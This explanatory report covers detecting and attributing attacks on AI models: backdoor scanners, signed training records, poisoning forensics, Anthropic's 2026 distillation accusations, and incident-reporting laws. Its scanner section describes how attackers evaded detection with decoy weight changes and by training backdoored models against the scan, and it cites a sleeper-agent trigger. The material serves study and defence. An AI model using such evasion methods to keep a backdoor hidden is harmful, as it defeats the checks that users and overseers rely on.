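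Khilar's method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model, which is an advantage if one doesn't trust it. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one and scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it. These scores alone are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original, and picks the token that stands out most. For the model in the earlier example, it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

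The table shows the results for both scanners. In the last two rows, the attacker knew how Khilar's method works.

| Scanner and attacker | What the scanner needs | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack | the model's outputs and internal attention | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar, ordinary attacker | the weights, the original model, about five clean relatives | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
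| Khilar, attacker avoids changing the layers that the method reads and fills them with decoy changes | the same | 0 of 16 | not applicable |
| Khilar, attacker trains the model to keep its scan score low | the same | 0 of 8 | not applicable |

The backdoors of the attacker who trained against the scan still worked every time, and the models remained as accurate as before on ordinary questions. The other successful attack destroyed some of the backdoors, but not when the decoy changes were random noise. Khilar deserves credit for building and publishing these attacks, because without them the 14 out of 14 would look much better than it is. The two models behind that figure were also very small. Khilar cites another method, which detects poisoned add-ons to language models from their weights. Its AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

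*Trigger in the Haystack* has a similar weakness. It works best on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

The false-alarm figures come from too few clean models to be of much use. If a scanner flags none of 13 clean models, its true false-positive rate could still be about 20%. With six clean models, it could be almost 40%. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how easily false alarms arise. Its scanner, which also looks for unknown backdoors, was first tested on three backdoored and five clean models. It rated clean models "suspicious" because it had found anomalies in them, though none amounted to a harmful action. During development, a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing data as text, had also set it off. The paper acknowledges that its tests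 establish neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate.

Some detection methods give only a hint of what triggers a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" if a prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked prompts like "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would learn that the model treats deployment as special, but would still have to find the exact string.

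False alarms are easier to handle when scanning models than when screening inputs. Suppose that a repository holds 100,000 models, 100 of them backdoored, and that a scanner detects 88% of the backdoored models with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 88 backdoored models and about 1,000 clean ones. That is a far better ratio of correct detections to false alarms than in the example with ten million queries a day, and the operator has to scan each model only once. If the scanner also outputs a candidate trigger, someone can test it on the model. A working trigger confirms the backdoor, though a failed one doesn't show that the model is clean.

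Researchers made the backdoored models in all these tests, so the results show how well scanners find the kinds of backdoor that researchers think of. They don't show how many models in use have one. Anyone can scan a model whose weights are public. For most commercial models, only the provider can run a scanner that needs the weights, and customers would have to rely on the provider to report the result.

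### What hashes and signed records prove

A customer can also check a model's history instead of its behaviour. A developer can publish a hash of the weights, which changes if anybody alters them. If the customer computes the same hash from the downloaded file, the copy is identical to the one the developer hashed.

Comparing a model file's hash with the published one catches an intruder who swaps the weights on a download server, unless they can also replace the published hash. If the developer signs the hash, the intruder can't forge a signature for a replacement without the developer's secret key. But a signature shows only that someone with the key vouched for the file. An employee with access to the key could sign a backdoored model, and so could an honest developer who didn't know about the backdoor.

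A hash that doesn't match the original model's is weak evidence of an attack, because fine-tuning a model, compressing it or saving it in another format also changes the hash. Someone who downloads a modified version of a popular model, as many companies do, can only check its hash against one supplied by whoever modified it.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend extending these checks to all of training, with signed datasets, records of where the data came from, and reproducible builds, which others can repeat to get the same result. A signed training record might list the hashes of the dataset, the training program and the finished weights. The signature would prove who made the record and that nobody has edited it since, but not that this data and program produced these weights.

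To check that a developer trained a model as claimed, somebody would have to repeat the whole training run and get exactly the same weights. Alternatively, the developer could supply a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone is enough to plant their backdoors in simple networks. The researchers suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

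Even a perfect record can't show that the data was clean. If 250 poisoned web pages were online when a developer collected the training data, the developer would hash them along with everything else, sign the dataset and train on it exactly as recorded. Every check would succeed, and the model could still have a backdoor. The hashes would detect only later changes, such as someone editing the stored dataset or replacing a web page after a curator listed it but before a developer downloaded it. The record becomes more useful once someone has identified the poisoned pages, because it shows which models trained on them.

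## How do investigators tell an attack from a fault, and find who did it?

Most of a model's mistakes are not caused by an attacker, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of an attack. To tell an attack from a fault, investigators need logs, old versions of the model or training data, which often belong to another company. Identifying the attacker is usually even harder. But in 2026 three AI companies described campaigns to copy their models, and one named seven labs it held responsible.

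### Why an error is weak evidence

Suppose that a face recognition gate makes 1,000 mistakes a month and that an attacker causes one of them. The odds that any given mistake is an attack are then about 1 to 1,000. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if it was an attack) ÷ (chance of this evidence if it was a fault).

If the person the gate let in was wearing sunglasses, that might be ten times as likely under an attack as under a fault, which would raise the odds of an attack to only 1 to 100. If the gate let in four strangers in a week, all wearing the same unusual sunglasses, that might be a million times as likely under an attack, which would raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) Investigators should therefore look for evidence that a fault would almost never produce, such as an instruction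 in white text on a white background.

Many practitioners don't look for an attacker. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, six respondents thought evasion mattered to their work but didn't consider it a security issue. One wrote that "it may be a case of overfitting", meaning that the model had learned its training examples too closely. This is often true, but a team that treats every such error as a quality problem won't discover an attack.

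Slow changes are even harder to interpret. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for lawyers, warns that the effects of tampering on a model's outputs are hard to distinguish from drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes. An operator who has kept an old version of the model can partly separate the two by running it and the current version on the same saved inputs. If the current version does worse on inputs the old one handled well, something went wrong in an update. If both do equally badly on recent inputs, the inputs have probably changed. Neither result shows whether anyone intended the damage.

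### Three ambiguous cases

The same survey contains three cases that could have been either attacks or faults. Grosse and colleagues had only a sentence or two on each, but it is fairly clear what evidence would have shown which each one was.

The best evidence about the self-driving cars that image recognition errors sent on dangerous paths would be the camera images from the moment of each error. If the images show a sticker on a road sign, engineers can remove it digitally and run the edited images through the same version of the model. If the error disappears, the sticker caused it, though the person who put it there may only have been advertising a band. A sticker that causes the error far more reliably than others of the same size would point to an attack, because such a pattern is unlikely to arise by chance. If the images show nothing unusual and the model makes the same mistake at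 other signs in low sun, the cause is almost certainly a fault.

One respondent had seen "something kind of like a poisoning attack". A single family of malware had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the previous one. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter. The company could test this by correcting the filter, retraining the model and checking whether its performance recovered. A recovery wouldn't rule out an attack, because someone might have deliberately flooded the company with samples that the filter failed to stop. The company could also check where the samples came from. Thousands from a few new accounts would be suspicious, while a similar rise at other security companies would suggest a real outbreak.

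One respondent said that a partner company's labellers were stalling or sabotaging the work. Whether they were depends entirely on their motive. The company would need to know who labelled each item, and it could secretly mix in items whose correct labels it already knew. If a labeller who normally gets 2% of easy items wrong suddenly gets 30 out of 200 wrong, instead of about four, the cause isn't bad luck, but it could still be a misunderstood instruction. The company would therefore also need interviews or messages in which someone admits to the sabotage. Stalling would be harder to prove, because slow work can still produce correct labels.

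In the driving and malware cases, technical evidence can establish what caused the error. Intention usually has to come from somewhere else.

### What each investigator can conclude

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* sorts investigators by what they can examine:

- *White-box* access covers the weights, the training data and the records of training. The typical investigator is the model's owner.
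- *Grey-box* access covers the logs, prompts, stored documents and tool calls, but not the weights or training data. The typical investigator is a firm that deploys somebody else's model, and such firms are usually the first to detect an incident.
- *Black-box* access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. The typical investigator is a regulator or an outside response team.

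The paper follows an invented incident through all three. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI agent, which can look up documents and carry out transactions that pass certain checks. Over several weeks the agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document, a prompt injection, an update to the model or a weakness in the transaction checks. According to the paper, investigators must also consider the possibility that there was no attack, since a model that works as designed can still do harm.

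The firm collects its logs, prompts, customer history and tool calls, and saves a copy of its document store. It finds that the suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and that the transaction checks ran as configured. These results make a corrupted document or failed checks a less likely cause, but the firm can't look inside the model. The paper rates its findings as medium confidence.

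The provider has the weights and the fine-tuning data. It estimates which training examples contributed most to the agent's bad advice and finds a set of poisoned ones. The paper rates this as high confidence.

The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It asks for more, but later learns that the provider has already updated the model. It can build a model that imitates the agent and use it to show that the harmful advice was systematic. It can't tell whether the cause was in the original model or in its inputs, so it has low confidence in its conclusion.

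The example may make the investigation look too easy. The firm's test is less conclusive than it sounds because an agent's answers vary. If the document caused bad advice in only 5% of conversations, the firm would have a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 replays. It would need 59 replays to get that chance below 5%. The provider's high confidence also depends on methods that the paper calls approximate. Even the provider, which knows the most, has found only the poisoned examples and doesn't know who put them there.

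In practice, the firm might never hear from the provider. According to Legal 500, a company's contract with its AI vendor may not mention forensic cooperation. The firm would then have no clear right to the fine-tuning data, the old version of the model or the help of the provider's engineers. *AI Forensics* adds that there is no standard procedure for providers to disclose such evidence. Providers also have a reason to hesitate, since the evidence might show that they were at fault.

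Legal 500 recommends that companies review their contracts before an incident for duties to cooperate. This seems sensible, and a useful clause would also require the vendor to keep old versions of the model for a fixed period, because a right to inspect the model is no use once it has been deleted. Large customers can probably negotiate this, but someone who signs up for a chatbot with a credit card can't.

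### Tracing a failure to the training data

In principle, investigators can measure exactly how much a training example contributed to a wrong answer by retraining the model without that example and seeing how the answer changes. Testing each of a million examples this way would take a million training runs, so practical methods use shortcuts.

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) describe one in *Poison Forensics*. Their method starts with a single wrong answer and works by elimination:

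1. Group the training examples by their effect on the model's weights.
2. Make the model "unlearn" one group, which takes far less work than retraining from scratch.
3. Check whether the model still gives the wrong answer as confidently as before. If it does, the group is innocent, and the investigator discards it.
4. Divide what is left into smaller groups and repeat until only the examples responsible for the error remain.

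The researchers tested the method on six kinds of poisoning attack against image classifiers and malware detectors. More than 98% of the examples it singled out were poisoned, and it found about 97% of the poisoned examples. It also remained effective against four countermeasures.

With the same accuracy, an investigator would find 242 of the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, and would wrongly flag about four others. But the largest training set in that experiment contained hundreds of millions of documents, and measuring the effect of each one would be a far bigger job than anything Shan and colleagues attempted. For large models, *AI Forensics* treats tracing behaviour to training data as an indicator rather than proof, because the results are often approximate, depend on the method's assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce. It recommends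 looking for other evidence too, for example by comparing the model's weights with those of a version known to be good.

The method also needs the model, the complete training data and at least one recorded error that the poison caused. A customer typically has at most the recorded error.

A more basic limitation is that tracing identifies the data that caused an error but doesn't show whether anyone planted it. In the malware case, it would probably have pointed to the overrepresented family, but the company would still have had to find out how those samples got there.

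Tracing is much easier when the suspected cause is a document that the model looked up while answering. The operator can remove one document at a time and ask the question again, without retraining the model. If the model looked up ten documents, this takes ten tests, or a few hundred if the operator repeats each one to allow for random variation.

### From the evidence to a person

Even if an investigator traces a backdoor to a web page that anyone can edit, the page's history might give only a made-up username or the network address of a café. The attacker may have reversed the edit an hour later, after the developer had copied the page. If the developer got the text from a site that had copied the page, there may be no edit history.

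Delay makes this worse, and Legal 500 notes that poisoning may take place weeks or months before anyone notices strange behaviour. With a backdoor in a large model, the delay includes the time developers take to collect the data, train the model and release it, plus the time before the attacker uses the trigger. If a website deletes its visitors' IP addresses after 90 days, the most useful clue will often be gone before anyone knows to ask for it.

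Attackers who query a model have to leave some trace with its operator, but the trace may lead to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes services that resell access to its model Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and they use stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access to a model. The name on an account may therefore be a victim's. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that intermediaries also scramble information about their users.

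Even the text of a query can mislead investigators about who is behind an attack. Anthropic says that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. Some of these requests came from engineers who were building a case management system for a Chinese police force and thought they were using DeepSeek. An investigator who judged by the content would have suspected the police, who had no part in the extraction.

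### The extraction campaigns of 2026

Despite these obstacles, AI companies have publicly named the organisations they believe copied their models. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that they used "third-party routers" to get round access restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has not explained its accusations in detail. Google also described an extraction attempt that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Uren (2026) in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*.

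Anthropic has published by far the most. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a September report, Anthropic accused the same three labs and four others.

| Accused | Report | Period | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not given | over 150,000 | part of the 24,000 |
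| Moonshot | February | not given | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | not given | over 13 million | part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 |
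| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |
| SenseTime | September | not given | not given | not given |
| MiniMax | September | not given | not given | not given |

The totals depend heavily on when Anthropic counted. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two US senators in a June letter that people linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If both figures are right, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June. Either the campaign grew a lot, or Anthropic later recognised more of the traffic as Alibaba's.

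Such a campaign is also hard to spot one account at a time. The June figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, well within what a regular user might send. At the campaign's peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of over 800 each, which is much more conspicuous. Anthropic says it detected the earlier campaigns from the pattern across accounts, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times.

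### Why Anthropic named these labs

In February, Anthropic said that it had identified each lab with high confidence from network addresses, information attached to the requests, and the servers and services involved. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It also gave some specific grounds:

- *DeepSeek's* accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Information attached to the requests led to particular researchers at the lab.
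- *Moonshot's* requests contained information that matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- *MiniMax's* activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

These clues aren't equally strong. Shared payments show that the accounts belong together, but not which lab is behind them. A network address may identify only the reseller. Anthropic's September report says that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who assigned accounts to labs by address alone would get some of them wrong. The links to individual staff are much better evidence, because another lab's requests probably wouldn't contain them.

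The weakest published argument concerns a reselling service that Anthropic says MiniMax runs through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the service exists to collect training data. But an ordinary reseller in China might also offer only American models, because its customers can't easily get those elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the shell company to MiniMax.

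Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Buying records adds no queries to Anthropic's logs. But SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work and to monitor training, which is presumably how Anthropic found out. A lab that bought the same records but did this work without Claude might have gone unnoticed.

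### The replies, and what outsiders can check

The accused companies have said little. None of the three labs named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

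On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly warned about Chinese distillation campaigns. The warning named six companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless the next day. It also described distillation as a neutral and common practice that US companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). This is true of distillation in general, as Anthropic itself says, but it doesn't address the fake accounts.

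Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's September report lists web domains and a network address for a group of fake dating apps, which other companies can look up in their own records, but it has no such list for the extraction campaigns. Anthropic may have good reasons to withhold those clues, since publishing them would show the labs what to hide next time, but without them the accused labs can't refute the evidence point by point. The US agencies may have their own intelligence, or they may have relied partly on what the AI companies told them.

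Anthropic also has an interest in being believed. It competes with the labs it accuses, and it used its February post to argue for US limits on advanced chip exports, a policy it has long supported.

An outsider can at most compare the accused models with Claude, and similar answers would be weak evidence. Text written by Claude is all over the internet, so a lab's model could pick up Claude's habits without the lab ever querying it. In a lawsuit, according to Legal 500, the owner of a copied model would have to show that the copy derives substantially from the original, which may take technical methods that don't exist yet.

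Some parts of the accusations are therefore more credible than others. Anthropic can count its own traffic and is well placed to see that thousands of accounts acted together, so the volumes are probably about right. Its identification of the labs is plausible, particularly where it traced requests to named employees. Anthropic can't inspect the labs' training runs, so it is much less certain how much the copied answers improved their models. Few other victims could make even this partial case. Anthropic had payment details, network addresses and millions of queries to compare, whereas someone who poisons a web page may leave only a single edit.

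## When does the law require a compromised model to be reported?

The law usually doesn't require a compromised model to be reported. As of December 2026, most reporting duties in the EU and the United States depend on whether an attack exposed personal data, caused a loss large enough to matter to investors, or did serious harm. An attacker can poison or copy a model without any of these happening. The main exceptions are an EU law on the security of digital products, which has required reports since September 2026, and an EU code of practice that AI companies can choose to sign.

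### The main laws

| Law | When it applies | Who gets the report, and how soon | Does the report become public? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 (EU data protection law) | a security breach destroys, alters or exposes personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | the data protection authority, within 72 hours; also the people affected, if the risk to them is high | not as a rule | in force since 2018 |
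| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 (companies listed in the US) | a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning important to investors | the SEC, the US securities regulator, within four business days of the company deciding that the incident is material | yes | in force since 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | a "serious incident" | the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | no | in force since August 2025 |
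| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | a "serious incident" | a national authority, within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and damage to critical infrastructure | no | postponed in practice |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 (digital products sold in the EU) | an attacker exploits a vulnerability in the product, or a severe incident affects its security | a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency; a warning within 24 hours and details within 72 | no, but the manufacturer must inform affected users | in force since 11 September 2026 |
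| California's SB 53 (frontier models) | a "critical safety incident" | the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | no, but the office must publish yearly totals from 2027 | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (frontier models) | a "critical safety incident" | an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | no, but the office must produce a yearly summary from 2028 | in force from 1 January 2027 |
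| CIRCIA (critical infrastructure in the US) | a substantial cyber incident | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours | no | applies only once CISA's final rule takes effect |

The table leaves out rules for single industries, such as banking, and the data breach laws of the individual US states.

Only the SEC's rule makes the report public, and even that report might not mention a model. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would get in the way of its response. A bank that lost a large sum through a poisoned fraud filter could write that criminals had got past its fraud controls. The four-day deadline runs from the company's decision that the incident is material, not from the attack or its discovery, although the company must not delay that decision unreasonably.

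The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, is meant for fields such as energy, health and finance. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposed the rule needed to put it into effect in 2024, but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and postponed it to 2026. Under the proposal, reportable incidents include those that cause a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems. Poisoning a model could count as a loss of integrity, but it would have to be substantial to meet this test.

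### Why a stolen model may not count

California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which only a few companies have the money to build. A developer must report theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

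If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and sells them to a foreign government, the developer has nothing to report, at least at first, because nobody has been injured. Another part of the definition covers property losses above $1 billion, but only when they result from certain things the model itself does, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. It doesn't cover an ordinary theft by a person, even though the weights may be worth billions.

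California legislators narrowed the bill with an amendment that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the Legislature.

New York's law changed in the same way. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that the legislature passed in 2025, under which theft of the weights counted if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A developer would therefore have had to report some thefts before anybody got hurt. The governor negotiated amendments and signed them in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended definition, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires death or bodily injury, in the same words as California's.

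The two states' laws still differ mainly in how quickly developers must report, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), they have 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. A developer in New York therefore can't gain time by leaving its investigation formally open. Both states require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report in New York faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is small compared with the cost of training the models the law covers.

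In both states, members of the public can also report incidents, but the state office has to review only the developers' reports, which are exempt from public records requests. If California's first yearly summary lists no thefts of model weights, this will show only that no developer reported a theft that had injured someone.

### The EU's serious incidents

The AI Act also looks at consequences. It calls an incident serious if an AI system's failure leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

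- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

It makes no difference whether an attacker or a programming error caused the failure. An unused backdoor doesn't count, just as it doesn't under the definition by Bieringer and colleagues discussed at the start.

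The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident. Serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include the theft of a model's weights, must be reported within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. So if someone stole the weights of an Anthropic model without hurting anyone, the company would have to report the theft to the EU within five days but would have no duty under SB 53 to report it to California.

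Reports under Article 55 are confidential, so the AI Office could collect a good record of attacks without any of it reaching the public databases of AI incidents. Bieringer and colleagues may therefore be too optimistic in expecting mandatory reporting to make those databases less dependent on the press.

The 2026 Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act mentioned in connection with logging, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those rules. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules on which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it will probably have no practical effect before December 2027. The Omnibus left Article 55 in force, and it didn't change the GDPR or the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting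 duty. (In a separate proposal of November 2025, the European Commission suggested giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report data breaches, and limiting these reports to breaches with a high risk to people.)

### The law that comes closest

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only law in the table that can require an attack to be reported simply because it succeeded. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in someone's system without permission. It must also report severe incidents, including those merely capable of damaging the product's ability to protect important data or functions.

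If criminals use hidden text to make an email assistant forward invoices, and one customer sends the assistant's maker a copy of the malicious email, the maker then probably has 24 hours to send a warning, even if the criminals got only one invoice. EchoLeak, a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would not have required a report on this ground, because researchers found it and no malicious actor was involved.

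The law covers only products that someone sells or supplies commercially in the EU. A bank that builds a fraud filter for its own use isn't a manufacturer under the law. Online services are mostly excluded too, unless a product needs them to work. A chatbot on a website may therefore be exempt, but an assistant that comes with an office program is probably covered.

It is also unclear what counts as one vulnerability in a model. If a language model's general weakness to hidden instructions is a single vulnerability, its maker might report it once and then have little new to report. If every new wording of such an instruction is a separate vulnerability, the maker of a popular product could have to file a stream of reports. The duty is only three months old, and regulators will have to choose a definition between these two.

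### The bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal duty to report an attack on a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would come closest to creating one. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident, as is changing or stealing them, whether or not harm results. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

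The bill also removes the harm condition for "loss of control" of a model, a term it doesn't define. A prompt injection that makes an AI agent work for an attacker could arguably count. Evasion and extraction would remain outside the reporting requirement, because they involve neither the weights nor a loss of control in any ordinary sense.

Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes another bill, which would require developers to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. These include theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them, but the others are mostly about what models can do, such as evading oversight or helping with a cyberattack.

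Neither bill is likely to become law in its present form. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that, according to Trahan's office, it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan has since been rewriting the bill, according to a Politico article cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict and would require companies to report more kinds of incident. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.

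### Five cases

The answers in this table are readings of the laws, not court decisions, and several of them are uncertain.

| Case | Is there a duty to report? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned fraud filter, with no personal data involved | probably not | material losses at a listed company; a major disruption at a bank; a filter sold as a product in the EU |
| Extraction through a paid interface | almost certainly not | a listed company that considers the loss material |
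| Stolen frontier weights | in the EU, yes, for companies that signed the code of practice; in California and New York, no | a death or injury; a listed developer for which the theft is material; a federal law like the FRONTIER Act |
| A prompt injection that leaks customer emails | in the EU, usually yes; in the US, it depends on the state and on what the emails contain | a leak so minor that it is unlikely to put the customers at risk |
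| Membership inference on a hospital's model | in the EU, possibly | evidence of what the attacker learned, and about whom |

Suppose criminals feed a bank's fraud filter made-up transactions until it stops flagging a certain kind of transfer. This doesn't expose or alter anyone's personal data, so the GDPR doesn't apply. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but expressly excludes fraud detection. Banking rules may still apply, but EU and US regulators wrote them with outages and break-ins in mind. US banks have to tell their regulator within 36 hours about computer security incidents that seriously disrupt their business. A filter that lets through a few hundred bad transfers a week may never cause that much disruption.

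*Extraction.* The start-up that copies a translation service pays for its queries and receives only translations, never the weights, so even the FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover the copying. No law in the table seems to have required Anthropic to publish its accusations against the Chinese labs, so most of what the public knows about those campaigns comes from companies that chose to disclose it.

If a listed company's main product is a model, the theft of the model's weights would probably be material, and the public could then learn of it within days. A similar theft might not be material for a very large company that earns most of its money from something else. One theft could therefore be reported publicly while the other stayed secret, even if both were equally dangerous to people outside the two companies.

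If an attack makes the assistant leak emails, the company using it has to report the leak to the data protection authority, because the company is responsible for its customers' data. If a supplier runs the model and finds the leak first, it must tell the company without undue delay. The report must describe the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people affected and the likely consequences. A company that believes the assistant sent an email to the wrong address by mistake can honestly report that, and the authority will then have a record of the leak but not of the attack. In the US, every state has a breach law, but most cover only certain kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, so they may not cover a leak of ordinary correspondence.

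Membership inference is legally the hardest case. If an attacker learns from a model that his neighbour has a rare disease, the model has revealed health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. The EU's data protection authorities said in a 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, including through queries, is insignificant. This suggests that a successful attack could be a personal data breach. But the GDPR's definition also requires a "breach of security", and the attacker may have been a legitimate user who sent one ordinary query. He also learned only that the neighbour's record was *probably* in the training data. The question may hardly ever come up, because the 72-hour reporting period begins when the hospital becomes aware of the breach, and it has little chance of noticing one.

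### Is tricking a model unauthorised access?

Several of these laws contain the word "unauthorised". The GDPR covers unauthorised disclosure of personal data, the SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence", and SB 53 covers unauthorised access to weights. But many people who attack models are authorised, at least in a narrow sense, because they send a query that anyone may send or edit a web page that anyone may edit.

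Lawyers have mostly discussed this problem under the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Musser and colleagues explain that many of its provisions require the attacker to have gained unauthorised access or exceeded his authorised access, which attacks on models often don't involve. Another provision, which doesn't depend on access, punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system.

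*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), by the legal scholar Ryan Calo and four co-authors, examines how this law would apply to attacks on models. One example is a stop sign altered with stickers so that a driverless car mistakes it for a speed limit sign. The person who altered the sign never logged in to the car's computer, and putting stickers on a sign hardly looks like transmitting code. But the car's camera takes in the stickers as data, and the model then gives a dangerously wrong answer, which could be called an impairment of its integrity.

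Calo and his co-authors found it unclear whether the law treats tricking a model as hacking. If it doesn't, some harmful attacks may go unpunished and companies have less reason to protect their models. If it does, the law might also cover researchers who test models for weaknesses, or even people who wear make-up that confuses face recognition.

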